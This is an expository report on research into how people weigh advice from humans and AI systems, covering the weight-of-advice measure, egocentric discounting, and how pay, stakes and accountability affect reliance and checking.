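# How stakes, incentives and accountability change the way people use advice

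## How the use of advice is measured, and what counts as a stake

Research on advice-taking, mostly in psychology and management, examines how people combine their own judgment with someone else's estimate or recommendation. The decision-maker makes the final judgment. The adviser supplies the estimate, and may be a colleague, a paid expert, a statistical formula or an AI system. A doctor given a computed risk score and a manager given a consultant's sales forecast face much the same problem. Each already has a view that differs from the advice, and must decide how much to revise that view.

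People who receive advice can follow it when their own judgment would have been better, which is called overreliance, or reject it when it would have been better than their own judgment, which is called underreliance. Outside the laboratory, they usually choose under some pressure, because money or somebody's health depends on the result, or because someone will later ask for their reasons. This pressure may lead them to use advice better, or it may only make them follow all advice more, or all advice less, without improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. Whether an experiment can separate these possibilities depends on what the experimenter measures.

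### The standard experiment

According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), Sniezek and Buckley introduced the usual procedure, the judge–advisor system, in 1995. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version. Thirty undergraduates answered fifteen questions on a computer about the dates of historical events, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. For each question they gave a best estimate, with a lower and an upper bound. They learned that there would be a second round only after answering all fifteen. They then saw the same questions again, each with their own first answer and the estimate of an adviser identified only by a letter. The computer drew that estimate at random from fifty answers given by earlier participants, so the advice was about as good as a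 student could expect from a classmate. The students then gave a final estimate and could use the advice however they liked. Yaniv never showed them the correct answers.

Each final estimate that was more accurate than average earned the student a bonus of one Israeli shekel, about 30 US cents at the time. Students could earn at most fifteen shekels this way, on top of a flat fee of twelve shekels or course credit. The bonus was small, but it gave them a reason to want the advice to help.

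The procedure needs a first estimate to measure how far the advice moved each person, but asking for one can also reduce how much people follow the advice. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found several in which people who had not first made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's. Laboratory figures may therefore understate how much people follow advice they see before forming their own view, as when someone opens a file and finds the recommendation at the top.

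### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, or WOA, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a decision-maker first says 100, the adviser says 160, and her final answer is 118. She has moved 18 of a possible 60, so her WOA is 0.30. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had moved to 160.

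A WOA of 0.30 measures only how far she moved toward the advice. If the true value is 150, her error falls from 50 to 32, but moving further would have reduced it more, so a WOA of 0.30 is underreliance. If the true value is 90, the same move raises her error from 10 to 28. In that case she should have ignored the adviser, and the same WOA is overreliance.

Researchers have reason to think that most people should move further toward advice than they do, because averaging two estimates often reduces error. When the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel. On Yaniv's sample screen for the Suez Canal question, the student's first answer is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so one answer is 36 years late and the other 39 years early, while the midpoint is off by a year and a half. When both estimates fall on the same side, the errors don't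 cancel, and the midpoint's error is the average of the two. So averaging never does worse, on average, than picking one of the two at random, and it often does much better.

How much weight advice should get depends on how accurate it is. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight on advice that minimises the expected squared error is the variance of the decision-maker's errors divided by the sum of both variances. If the adviser and the decision-maker are equally accurate, that weight is 0.5. If the adviser's error variance is half the decision-maker's, it is two thirds. If the advice is the average of four independent estimates, each as accurate as the decision-maker's, it is 0.8. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that many experiments supply expert advice, in which case even an equal split gives the advice too little weight. The benchmark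 of 0.5 used throughout this literature is therefore only a convenient default.

### Egocentric discounting

People move less than halfway toward the advice. The mean weight Yaniv's students gave it was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had a personal average below 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this pattern egocentric discounting, meaning that people give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants because they favour their own estimates.

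The largest tally comes from Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, who pooled 129 separate samples with 17,296 participants. The mean WOA was 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. What experimenters told participants about the adviser made the clearest difference. Descriptions that suggested low-quality advice went with a mean of 0.32, neutral descriptions with 0.37, and descriptions that suggested high quality with 0.48. People treated an adviser about whom they knew nothing in particular almost as warily as one they had reason to doubt. (Bailey and colleagues describe these two groups as no different, although their own regression does show a small gap.)

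The true average may be somewhat lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, as studies that show little advice-taking appear to be missing. Researchers also usually score a move away from the advice as 0, which raises the mean. More important for the question of pressure, the figures of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 group advice by how it was described. Bailey and colleagues could code whether the advice was accurate for only 35 per cent of the effects in the pool. The figures show that people respond to a label, which can help or harm them depending on whether the label is honest.

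The reason people discount advice is less settled than the fact that they do. Yaniv's explanation is that a decision-maker can recall the reasons behind her own estimate but has no access to the adviser's, so she always has more evidence for her own. A rival explanation is that people believe they are better than others. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared the two explanations and found neither adequate. Its participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined other people's estimates, even though the feedback on past accuracy was identical.

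### Three habits inside one mean

Few people consistently move 39% of the way toward the advice they hear, though a mean weight of 0.39 might suggest that they do. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice-taking as two steps. The decision-maker first makes a quick choice to reject the advice outright, adopt it outright, or compromise. Only if she compromises does she take the more laborious step of deciding where between the two estimates to settle. Weights cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in the middle, and the zeros lower the mean.

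Suppose that people reject the advice in 40 of 100 decisions, adopt it in 10, and compromise in 50, giving it a weight of 0.4. The mean weight is 0.30. If some pressure then turns ten of the rejections into adoptions, the mean rises to 0.40. A researcher who looked only at the mean might conclude that people had begun to weigh the advice more carefully, even though the compromises had not changed. Himmelstein and Budescu found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people took more advice from algorithms than from humans. The difference came from the quick first choice, where more people adopted the algorithm's answer whole, and not from the weight given by those who compromised.

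### Asking, weighting and discriminating

Researchers use "advice-taking" loosely for at least three things: whether a person asks for advice, how much weight she gives it once she has it, and whether she follows it more when it is right than when it is wrong. In this report, "discrimination" means the third. In most laboratory studies, participants don't ask for advice but get it whether they want it or not. Kämmer and colleagues classify about 69 per cent of the studies they reviewed as dealing with the use of advice, and only 29 per cent as dealing with asking for it or giving it.

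*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed five seasons of a Norwegian television show in which 49 contestants estimated unusual quantities, such as how far a cow walks in a day, and tried to beat the average answer of viewers at home. The prize could in theory reach 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. Contestants could consult friends or family, celebrities in the studio, and the average answer from their home town, each once per show.

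Contestants asked for help far more often as the money grew. In the seasons with eight rounds, nobody sought help in the first round and about 85 per cent did in each of the last two, although the questions had not become measurably harder. But in the final round, where the pot averaged about a month's Norwegian salary, its size had no correlation with how much weight contestants gave the advice (WOA, r = 0.001). Contestants would have been about as accurate if they had ignored all the advice. They and their advisers erred in the same direction four times out of five, so averaging their estimates cancelled little of the error.

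Contestants could get advice only three times and had good reason to save it, so we cannot tell from the show whether people ask for more advice under high stakes when it is plentiful. The final-round correlation is based on 39 cases, and its confidence interval, from −0.31 to 0.32, is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. The mean WOA over the whole show was 0.58, well above the laboratory average, and contestants rejected advice outright only 12 per cent of the time, against 25 to 60 per cent in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite. These differences could be due to the money, but they could equally be due to the cameras, the difficulty of the questions, or the awkwardness of ignoring a relative on national television.

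To measure discrimination, a researcher has to know which advice was good and compare the weight people gave it with the weight they gave bad advice. Neither the mean WOA nor final accuracy provides this comparison. People can discriminate in this way and still discount advice in general. In Yaniv's summary of the experiments with Kleinberger, people were sensitive to whether advice was good or poor but discounted both.

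### When the answer is yes or no

Many real decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether an official grants a permit or a radiologist calls a patient back. WOA cannot measure the use of advice in these cases, because a person cannot move part of the way from no to yes. Treffenstädt notes that researchers then usually count the share of final decisions that match the advice, which is a coarse measure unless each person makes many decisions. It also counts cases where the decision-maker would have made the same choice without the advice.

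A cleaner measure uses only disagreements, where the first answer and the advice differ and exactly one of them is right. The follow rate is the share of these cases in which the decision-maker switches to the advice, and the override rate is the share in which she keeps her own answer. If nobody recorded a first answer, an override is any final decision that differs from the advice, and some decisions counted as following the advice come from people who already agreed with it.

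Calculating these rates separately for right and wrong advice directly measures how well people discriminate between the two. The table shows three invented decision-makers. Each has 100 disagreements with an adviser who is right in 80 of them, then 100 with another who is right in 40.

| Habit | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions, adviser right in 80 | Correct decisions, adviser right in 40 |
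|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, unselective | 70% | 70% | 62 | 46 |
| Heavy, unselective | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| Selective | 80% | 30% | 78 | 74 |

With the good adviser, the moderate and the selective decision-maker both follow 70 per cent of the advice, but the selective one gets sixteen more decisions right. The heavy follower also does better than the moderate one, despite being no better at judging when to follow, because the adviser is usually right. With the poor adviser, the heavy follower does worse than the moderate one. Being able to tell good advice from bad does not guarantee the best result, since someone who followed the good adviser every time would get 80 decisions right, two more than the selective decision-maker.

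Results from estimation tasks may not carry over to choices of this kind. Bailey and colleagues left choice tasks out of their meta-analysis, and Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence of egocentric discounting in them. In one experiment they describe, participants who had to say whether a hypothetical share price would rise or fall relied on their advisers more than the advisers' track records warranted. It would therefore be rash to assume that people making yes-or-no decisions usually rely on advice too little.

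### Four kinds of pressure

A stake is anything the decision-maker or other people could gain or lose from the outcome. Experimenters have raised the pressure on decision-makers in four main ways, and there is no strong reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

Pay for accuracy is the simplest of the four pressures. It is an incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on the decision-maker's own performance, and Yaniv's shekel is an example. Because it is the pressure most directly tied to being close to the truth, it should be the most likely to improve how well people tell good advice from bad. It can only do so if they have some way to tell the difference that they were not already using.

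Charging for advice works differently, because people pay the fee whether or not the advice turns out to be right. According to Kämmer and colleagues, people ask for advice less often when they have to pay for it, but they give more weight to advice they have paid for, probably because they take the price as a sign of quality.

Another stake is harm to others, such as a patient or an applicant, in which case the decision-maker may lose no money. Experimenters can rarely cause such harm, so they describe it instead. Løhre and Halkjelsvik mention a study in which general practitioners estimated the probability of cancer from realistic but hypothetical cases and gave an algorithm's advice a mean weight of 0.54. That is high by laboratory standards, but the algorithm had been validated and no patient was at risk, so the weight may reflect the algorithm's quality more than the seriousness of the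 subject.

The last is accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to others, with consequences for oneself. The decision-maker now needs an answer she can defend, which may not be the most accurate one. It matters whether her audience will judge how she decided or how things turned out. Advice can be part of the defence. Yaniv cites earlier work in which accountants on complex audits sought advice partly to strengthen the case for their decisions, and notes that asking someone else also spreads responsibility for the outcome.

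Real decisions usually combine several of these pressures. The game-show contestant had money at risk and an audience watching, and an official using an AI forecast may risk harm to the public and an inquiry afterwards. An experiment can separate the effects by changing one pressure at a time. If it also records whether the advice was right, it can show whether each pressure turns the moderate decision-maker in the table into the selective one, the heavy follower, or someone who overrides good and bad advice alike.

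## When checking advice is worth the effort

If a person already used advice as well as possible, higher stakes would give her a reason to work harder, either on her own estimate or on finding out how good the advice is. If she then followed the advice more or less closely than before, it would be because of what she had learned, not just because the stakes had gone up.

### The best weight is the same at any stake

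Suppose a decision-maker's own estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 20, and the advice has errors with a standard deviation of 10. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent. If she gives the advice a weight of w, the expected squared error of her final answer is

(1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 100

Putting more weight on the advice shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at (1 − w) × 400 = w × 100, so the best weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. This matches the formula given earlier, own error variance divided by the sum of both variances. The expected squared error is then 80, compared with 400 if she ignored the advice and 100 if she adopted it outright. At a weight of 0.4, close to the laboratory average, it would be 160, twice the minimum.

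If each unit of squared error costs her an amount of money k, both terms are multiplied by k, which cancels when she looks for the lowest total, so the best weight is still 0.8. If k rises tenfold, a weight of 0.4 wastes ten times as much money, but the best weight doesn't change. This result doesn't depend much on using squared error. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.8 is best under any penalty that grows with the size of the miss and treats high and low misses alike. Correlated errors do change the best weight (a correlation of 0.5 makes it exactly 1 in this example), but k still cancels.

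Prizes for beating a rival are an exception. If two analysts see the same forecast and only the more accurate one gets a bonus, the weaker analyst may do better to depart from the forecast, because if her rival copies it, copying it too can only earn her a tie. Penalties that are larger for errors in one direction are another exception. An engineer who loses far more by underestimating a flood than by overestimating it should aim above her best guess, and further above it the more unequal the penalties are. WOA would count this caution as more use of advice if the advice was higher than her first estimate, and as less if it was lower.

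Effort matters because it can change the inputs to the formula. If the decision-maker reworks her own estimate until its standard deviation falls from 20 to 10, the best weight on the advice drops from 0.8 to 0.5, so she is right to follow it less.

She could also spend the effort on checking the adviser. Suppose half her advice comes from a good source, with a standard deviation of 10, and half from a poor one, with a standard deviation of 40. If she can't tell them apart, the best single weight to give the advice is 0.32, and her expected squared error is 272. If she finds out which is which, she can give the good source a weight of 0.8 and the poor one 0.2, and her expected squared error falls to 200. Suppose finding out costs her £10 of time. If each squared unit of error costs 20p, she saves £14.40, so checking is worthwhile. If it costs 10p, she saves only £7.20, so it isn't. Higher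 stakes can therefore lead people to distinguish better between good and poor advice, provided they are able to find out which is which. Her average weight would also rise, from 0.32 to 0.50, but her accuracy improves because she now treats the two sources differently.

### Accepting an answer or working it out

In the standard estimation experiment, people make their own estimate before they see the advice. People who use AI systems often see the AI's answer first and then decide whether to work out their own. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) described this choice with a simple model. They used it to train AI systems but did not test it on people. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) used the model to explain overreliance.

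The decision-maker can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. She gains a reward γ if the final answer is correct and pays a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving also costs her effort, worth λ, whether or not she gets it right. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right in this case, and P_H the probability that she would be right if she solved it. Her expected payoffs are:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

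Solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She should accept when the first is at least as large as the second. Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β leaves

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

In this model, "stakes" means γ + β, the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong. Because solving the problem herself always takes some effort, the user's threshold for accepting the AI's answer is always below her own accuracy. In some cases, therefore, she does better by her own reckoning to accept the AI's answer even though she would have been more accurate. Bansal and colleagues give the extreme example of a user who never makes mistakes but finds solving effortful. If a right answer earns her 1, a wrong one loses her 1, and the effort of solving takes away 0.5, she should accept any answer that has at least a 75 per cent chance of being right.

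The table shows what happens to someone who would be right 70 per cent of the time and whose effort costs 0.02. The last two columns cover a case where the AI has an even chance of being right.

| Stakes (γ + β) | Accepts the AI's answer from | Value of the accuracy gained by solving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.012 | Accept |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.040 | Solve |
| 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.400 | Solve |

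At the lowest stakes, she gives up 20 percentage points of accuracy to save work. Most of the correction comes when the stakes rise from 0.06 to 0.20, which raises the threshold by 23 points. A further tenfold increase adds only 9.

The stakes in the formula are her own, and her employer's may be much larger. If a wrong answer costs the employer 2.00 but changes her pay by only 0.06, she will accept every answer with a probability between 0.37 and 0.69 of being right, but her employer would want her to solve nearly all of those problems herself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this mismatch in a theoretical model. They find that access to AI can make workers who are poor at spotting its mistakes less valuable to their employer, even when every worker chooses rationally and knows exactly how good the AI is.

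The model in which people either accept advice or solve the problem themselves can produce only overreliance, so it can't explain egocentric discounting. In Yaniv's experiment, the students had already made their estimates, so taking the advice saved them no work. Higher stakes should reduce reliance on an AI whose answer saves people effort, but that reasoning doesn't apply when they have already done the work. Results from one kind of experiment may therefore not hold in the other.

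### What higher stakes cannot repair

A higher threshold helps a decision-maker tell good advice from bad only if she knows something about the case in front of her. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time on half the cases and 40 per cent of the time on the other half. If she can see which half a case belongs to, she accepts everything when the stakes are 0.06 and gets 65 per cent right. At 0.20 she accepts the reliable answers, solves the other cases herself, and gets 80 per cent right. If she knows only that the AI is right 65 per cent of the time overall, she accepts everything at both 0.06 and 0.20. At 2.00 she solves everything herself and gets 70 per cent right. The higher stakes have made her stop accepting advice altogether without making her more selective, and she is less accurate than a person with a tenth of the stakes and a useful confidence score.

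Higher stakes do not correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues assume that users are rational and take the AI's stated confidence as accurate. Suppose the AI claims to be 90 per cent sure but is right half the time. A user who believes the claim, and expects to be right 70 per cent of the time on her own, will accept the answer however high the stakes, because the confidence she requires never rises above 70 per cent.

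If she overestimates her own accuracy, higher stakes can make her less accurate. Say she believes she would be right 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 45 per cent, and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time. At stakes of 0.06, she accepts the AI's answer to save effort and is right 60 per cent of the time. At 2.00, she solves the problem herself, and her accuracy falls to 45 per cent. An experienced auditor who overrides a sound decision aid because the audit is important could be making this mistake.

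People can also check an AI's work without redoing it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the chance of finding an error as rising with the time spent looking, though each extra minute adds less than the one before. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and causes 600 minutes of later work if missed. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. Under the model, someone who faces a 10 per cent chance of error should check for about 12 minutes. If a missed error causes ten times as much later work, they should check for about 24 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with an error falls from 0.85 to 0.08 per cent.

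By the same formula, a less skilled checker who needs fifty minutes on average to find an error, and would lose 600 minutes by missing one, should check for only about eight minutes, even though she will miss roughly 85 per cent of the errors. If she would lose 6,000 minutes, she should check for two hours. In Lijo's model she will find any error if she looks long enough, so more time can make up for less skill. But extra time does not help someone who cannot recognise the error when she sees it.

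Lijo shows that a checker who underestimates an AI's error rate will work faster and let more errors through. He tested this on an AI reviewer that checked another AI's drafts against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of drafts. When he gave it the true rate, it let none through. The test shows that this effect can occur in a system given explicit costs, but it isn't evidence of how people behave.

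Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses to illustrate what weak checking might look like. The clinician matched the expert panel on 17 of 38 cases alone and on 15 with the AI's help, in about a third less time. The AI alone matched the panel on 14. Under their model, this means the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. But the clinician's two scores differ by only two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to fit the model to data, not as a test of it.

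The broadest evidence on whether pay improves accuracy comes from *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 experiments. Its framework, borrowed from the economics of production, treats effort as labour and a person's skills and knowledge as capital. How much the two produce depends on the task. Most often, higher pay made no difference to average performance, although it usually made performance less variable. Pay did often help in judgment tasks where trying harder produces better answers. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated violations of rational choice.

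Their review covers many kinds of task, not advice in particular, but its distinction between effort and skill applies to advice too. A 2015 study of online workers by Ho and colleagues, cited by Holstein and colleagues, also supports the distinction. It found that performance pay raised quality only on tasks where more effort could improve the work. Pay should therefore help people use advice when they have something to inspect, such as the adviser's reasons or a confidence score, and know how to inspect it. Yaniv's students had only an estimate and a letter identifying the adviser. They could think harder about their own answers, but more thought would hardly have helped them judge whether adviser K was reliable.

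### A bonus for working alone

Holstein and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from the model. If people accept AI answers because solving is costly, an employer could pay them to solve. With a bonus θ for a correct answer that the decision-maker works out herself, the rule becomes: accept when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β)

A bonus of λ ÷ P_H offsets the effort, so she accepts the AI's advice only when it is at least as likely as she is to be right. A larger bonus causes underreliance, because she then rejects some advice that is more likely to be right than her own answer.

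The researchers tested the idea on 180 people recruited online in the United States, with 60 in each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to classify up to thirty distorted photographs into sixteen categories. Each photograph came with the AI's label and the AI's confidence, shown in one of four bands from very low to very high. Participants either accepted the label or moved to a screen that listed all sixteen categories and no longer showed the AI's label. The researchers chose the photographs using earlier data on how people and the AI performed. The two had done about equally well on ten of them, the AI had done better on another ten, and people had done better on the remaining ten.

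Under standard pay, participants earned 6p for each correct answer. The flat-bonus scheme paid 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if the participant had chosen to solve. The targeted scheme also paid 3p for a correct answer, but added 6p for solving correctly on the fifteen images where the AI's confidence was below 50 per cent, and nothing on the others. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer. A participant could earn at most £1.80 in each scheme, so the experiment does not test higher stakes. It tests what happens when part of the pay for accuracy becomes pay for working alone. (Other experiments with AI advisers have varied the pay for accuracy itself.)

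With the figures used earlier, a 70 per cent chance of solving correctly and 2p of effort, participants in the targeted scheme should never accept the AI's answer when there is a bonus and should almost always accept it when there is none. The actual difference was in the same direction but smaller, as they accepted 10 per cent of answers with a bonus on offer and 45 per cent without.

Participants accepted the AI's answer at an overall rate of 0.505 under standard pay, 0.130 with the flat bonus and 0.199 with the targeted one. The last two figures probably exaggerate the drop. Holstein and colleagues weighted each participant's rate by its precision, using a formula that gives the most weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted the answer. When few people accept much, this pulls the average towards zero. Averaging the published rates for the three types of image gives 0.48,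 0.21 and 0.33, in the same order, so the drop is still large.

| Images | Accepted: standard | Accepted: flat bonus | Accepted: targeted bonus | Correct: standard | Correct: flat bonus | Correct: targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI about equal | 0.485 | 0.177 | 0.324 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.599 |
| AI better | 0.734 | 0.297 | 0.523 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| People better | 0.221 | 0.154 | 0.131 | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |

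Participants on standard pay were already fairly selective. They accepted the AI's answer 51 percentage points more often where it outperformed people than where people outperformed it. This gap shrank to 39 points with the targeted bonus and 14 with the flat one, because both bonuses reduced acceptance most where the AI outperformed people. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a separate experiment with a similar result, in which three measures against overreliance reduced it in some versions but generally did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

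On the images where the AI did better, acceptance dropped from 0.734 to 0.297 with the flat bonus, yet the share of correct answers rose slightly. This is probably because many participants chose "solve" and then entered the label the AI had just shown them, which earned them the bonus. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of "solved" answers that matched the AI's at 0.454 with the flat bonus, 0.318 with the targeted one and 0.173 under standard pay. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, since anyone who correctly solves an image that the AI also got right will give the same answer. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve for the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. Participants with the flat bonus also got through the most images, about 27 in five minutes, against 25 under standard pay and 24 with the targeted bonus, which would be unlikely if they were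 doing much more independent work.

Part of the problem is that the bonus depended on a click that participants could make without doing the work it was meant to show. In Huang and colleagues' model, more workers check what the AI produces when they are paid for checking that the employer can observe. An employer who tried this would still need a way to tell real checking from the appearance of it.

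Holstein and colleagues also report that the targeted bonus improved overall accuracy from 0.643 to 0.653, with a t statistic of 5.04 and an effect size, d, of 0.09. These two statistics are incompatible. The effect size is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, t should be about 5.5 times d, or about 0.5. A result usually needs a t of about 2 to count as significant. An effect this small would give a t of 5.04 only with around 6,700 people in each group. The test probably treated the participants' weights as numbers of people. Under the published formula, a participant who classified 25 images and got 64 per cent right has a weight of about 109, and sixty such weights add up to roughly 6,500.

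The accuracy gain is weakly supported. The most interesting result, the rise from 0.499 to 0.573 on images where people did better than the AI, has a recalculated t of about 1.4, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 18. The overall fall in acceptance of the AI's answers is much better supported, with recalculated t values between 7 and 9. The fall is also well supported for both bonuses on images where the AI did better. On images where people did better, where accepting the AI's answer is overreliance, the fall is reasonably clear for the targeted bonus (t of about 2.4) but uncertain for the flat one (1.5).

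## Paying for accuracy when the adviser is a person

Paying a decision-maker for accuracy could make her rely on another person's advice either less or more. She might put more care into her own estimate and trust it more, or she might be more willing to give up an estimate she is attached to, because keeping it now costs her money. Researchers often claim that the second effect is stronger, so that people rely more on advice when paid for accuracy.

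### Where the claim comes from

The claim usually goes back to three works, all written or co-written by Reeshad Dalal: a 2001 study of his own, an experiment by Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004), in *Improving judgement with prepaid expert advice*, and a review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*. The review adds no new data, so at most two studies support the claim, and they don't come from independent teams.

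In the 2004 experiment, Sniezek and colleagues varied whether the adviser was an expert or a novice and whether there was money to be earned. They also varied when the money was committed, which is a question about paying for advice. They report that expertise and reward influenced the quality of the advice, how much decision-makers used it, and the quality of the final decisions. Their abstract groups the two together and gives no separate figure for the reward.

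The quality of the advice also changed. Expertise would affect it, but money may have too, if advisers took more care when they had something to gain. In that case, decision-makers may have relied more on the advice because they noticed it was better, and the experiment would be weak evidence of how pay affects reliance on advice when its quality stays the same.

People could even rely more on advice while using it less well. Suppose the errors of both people have a standard deviation of 20 when nobody is paid, and paying the adviser reduces hers to 10. The best weight on the advice, by the formula given earlier, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the decision-maker's WOA rises from 0.3 to 0.4, her estimates improve, but she is now 0.4 below the best weight instead of 0.2. A researcher who looked only at the WOA, or only at the accuracy of the final answers, would conclude that the incentives had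 worked.

In 2006, Bonaccio and Dalal listed reward and the type of task among the features of the environment that might affect advice-taking. They wrote that pooling the results would have to wait until there were enough studies of each feature.

### What the pooled experiments show

Bailey and colleagues pooled the studies sixteen years later. For pay, they recorded only whether the experimenters in each sample had told participants that accurate estimates would earn a reward, so a few cents and a generous bonus count the same. They could not get the data from the 2004 experiment, the main source of the claim, so their meta-analysis tests the claim separately from it.

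Pay, the description of the adviser, and the type of question (whether it had one correct answer or was a matter of opinion or forecast) each predicted WOA when tested alone. When Bailey and colleagues put all three into one model, only the description still predicted WOA independently. In the main text of their article, they don't give a coefficient for pay or say whether paid participants took more advice or less. But they do list every sample's pay rule and WOA, which allows a rough check. The averages below count each sample equally, whatever its size, and are cruder than the model.

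| Samples | Mean WOA, accuracy paid | Mean WOA, accuracy not paid |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 (72 samples) | 0.42 (57 samples) |
| Opinions and forecasts | 0.44 (6) | 0.47 (22) |
| One correct answer | 0.36 (64) | 0.39 (33) |
| One correct answer, without Schultze's experiments | 0.39 (47) | 0.39 (33) |

(Four samples that mixed both types of question appear only in the first row.)

People took slightly less advice when they were paid for accuracy, contrary to the common claim. Much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Experimenters can pay for accuracy only when a question has a correct answer, so nearly all the paid samples dealt with topics such as distances, dates and calories. People follow advice less on such questions. When the adviser's description suggested neither high nor low quality, they moved 35 per cent of the way toward the advice on questions with a correct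 answer and 55 per cent on the others.

The rest of the difference depends heavily on one line of research. Seventeen of the paid samples come from German experiments by Schultze and co-authors, whose participants had a mean WOA of only 0.26. Without these samples, the paid and unpaid averages for factual questions are the same. That comparison is not a valid estimate of the effect of pay, because the samples were excluded after the results were known. Paid samples also differ far more from one another than they do, on average, from unpaid ones. The mean WOA was 0.11 in one paid experiment on calories and 0.69 in one on guessing weights.

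Another reason the adviser's description came out as the only predictor with an effect of its own is that some experimenters described the adviser as an expert to one set of participants and as a novice to another, keeping everything else the same. Pay almost never varied like this. Every sample in the list is either paid or unpaid, so comparing the two means comparing different experiments, with different questions, participants and advisers. Bailey and colleagues attribute 57 per cent of the variation in WOA to differences within samples, and pay can't account for any of that. Their result is therefore weak evidence that pay has no effect, but better evidence that any effect is too small to stand out from the ordinary differences between experiments.

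The meta-analysis also partly tests whether pay makes people more selective. If it does, paid participants should follow highly rated advisers more than unpaid participants do, and poorly rated ones less. Bailey and colleagues analysed the two groups of advisers separately and found that pay didn't predict WOA in either. Only 24 samples included an adviser whose description suggested poor advice, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. It also tests only how people respond to descriptions of advisers, so it can't show whether pay helps people follow right advice more than wrong advice.

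### Good advice that people refused

In most of these experiments, paid participants had to guess how good the advice was. In *When Good Advice is Ignored*, Ronayne and Sgroi (2018) gave participants this information. About 1,500 people recruited online completed one task that depended on skill and one that depended on luck. Their answers in each task determined their probability of winning a 50-cent bonus. They could then replace their answers with another participant's and take on that person's chance of winning. The researchers told them how switching would change their expected earnings, and avoided the words "advice" and "adviser".

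Fewer than 3 per cent of participants accepted the other person's answers when these were worse than their own. When the other person's answers were better, about a quarter still refused them and gave up money, even though the right choice was plain. By the standard set out at the start, participants still discriminated very well, since they followed most of the good advice and hardly any of the bad.

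Participants refused advice for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. They refused more often when the adviser had done better through skill rather than luck. When the researchers paid the adviser $100 instead of 50 cents, acceptance fell by about 5.5 percentage points. Participants were also more likely to keep their own answers if they scored high on a questionnaire about the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already put into it. Ronayne and Sgroi estimate that the participants least prone to the fallacy accepted good advice at a rate 21 percentage points higher than the most prone in the luck task, and 16 points higher in the skill task.

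Refusing the other person's answers cost participants little. If those answers would have raised someone's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, she gave up 10 cents on average by keeping her own. Participants accepted more often when the gain was larger, but the prize was fixed and the gain was larger only because the other person's answers were better, so this is not evidence of an effect of stakes. A prize ten times as large would raise the cost of refusing without changing the quality of the advice, and it might well reduce the refusals.

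This suggests that people ignore good advice for two reasons, and that pay can directly address only one. If someone knows the advice is better but prefers her own answer, she stands to lose more money by keeping it as the reward grows. But a larger reward doesn't help people who, like Yaniv's students, can't tell that the advice is better.

### A month's salary on television

Laboratory bonuses are small, and people might take advice more seriously if substantial sums depended on it. The best available evidence on this is the Norwegian game show described earlier. Løhre and Halkjelsvik had data on 382 estimates by the 49 contestants, who received advice on 147 of them. WOA can be calculated for 144 of these, because in the other three the advice exactly matched the contestant's first answer.

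Each extra NOK 1,000 at stake made a contestant about 2 percentage points more likely to ask for advice. In the last three seasons, the sums rose from NOK 5,000 to NOK 30,000 during a show, which would mean an increase of about 50 points. But unused help was worthless at the end of the show, so these figures partly reflect contestants using up the help they had saved.

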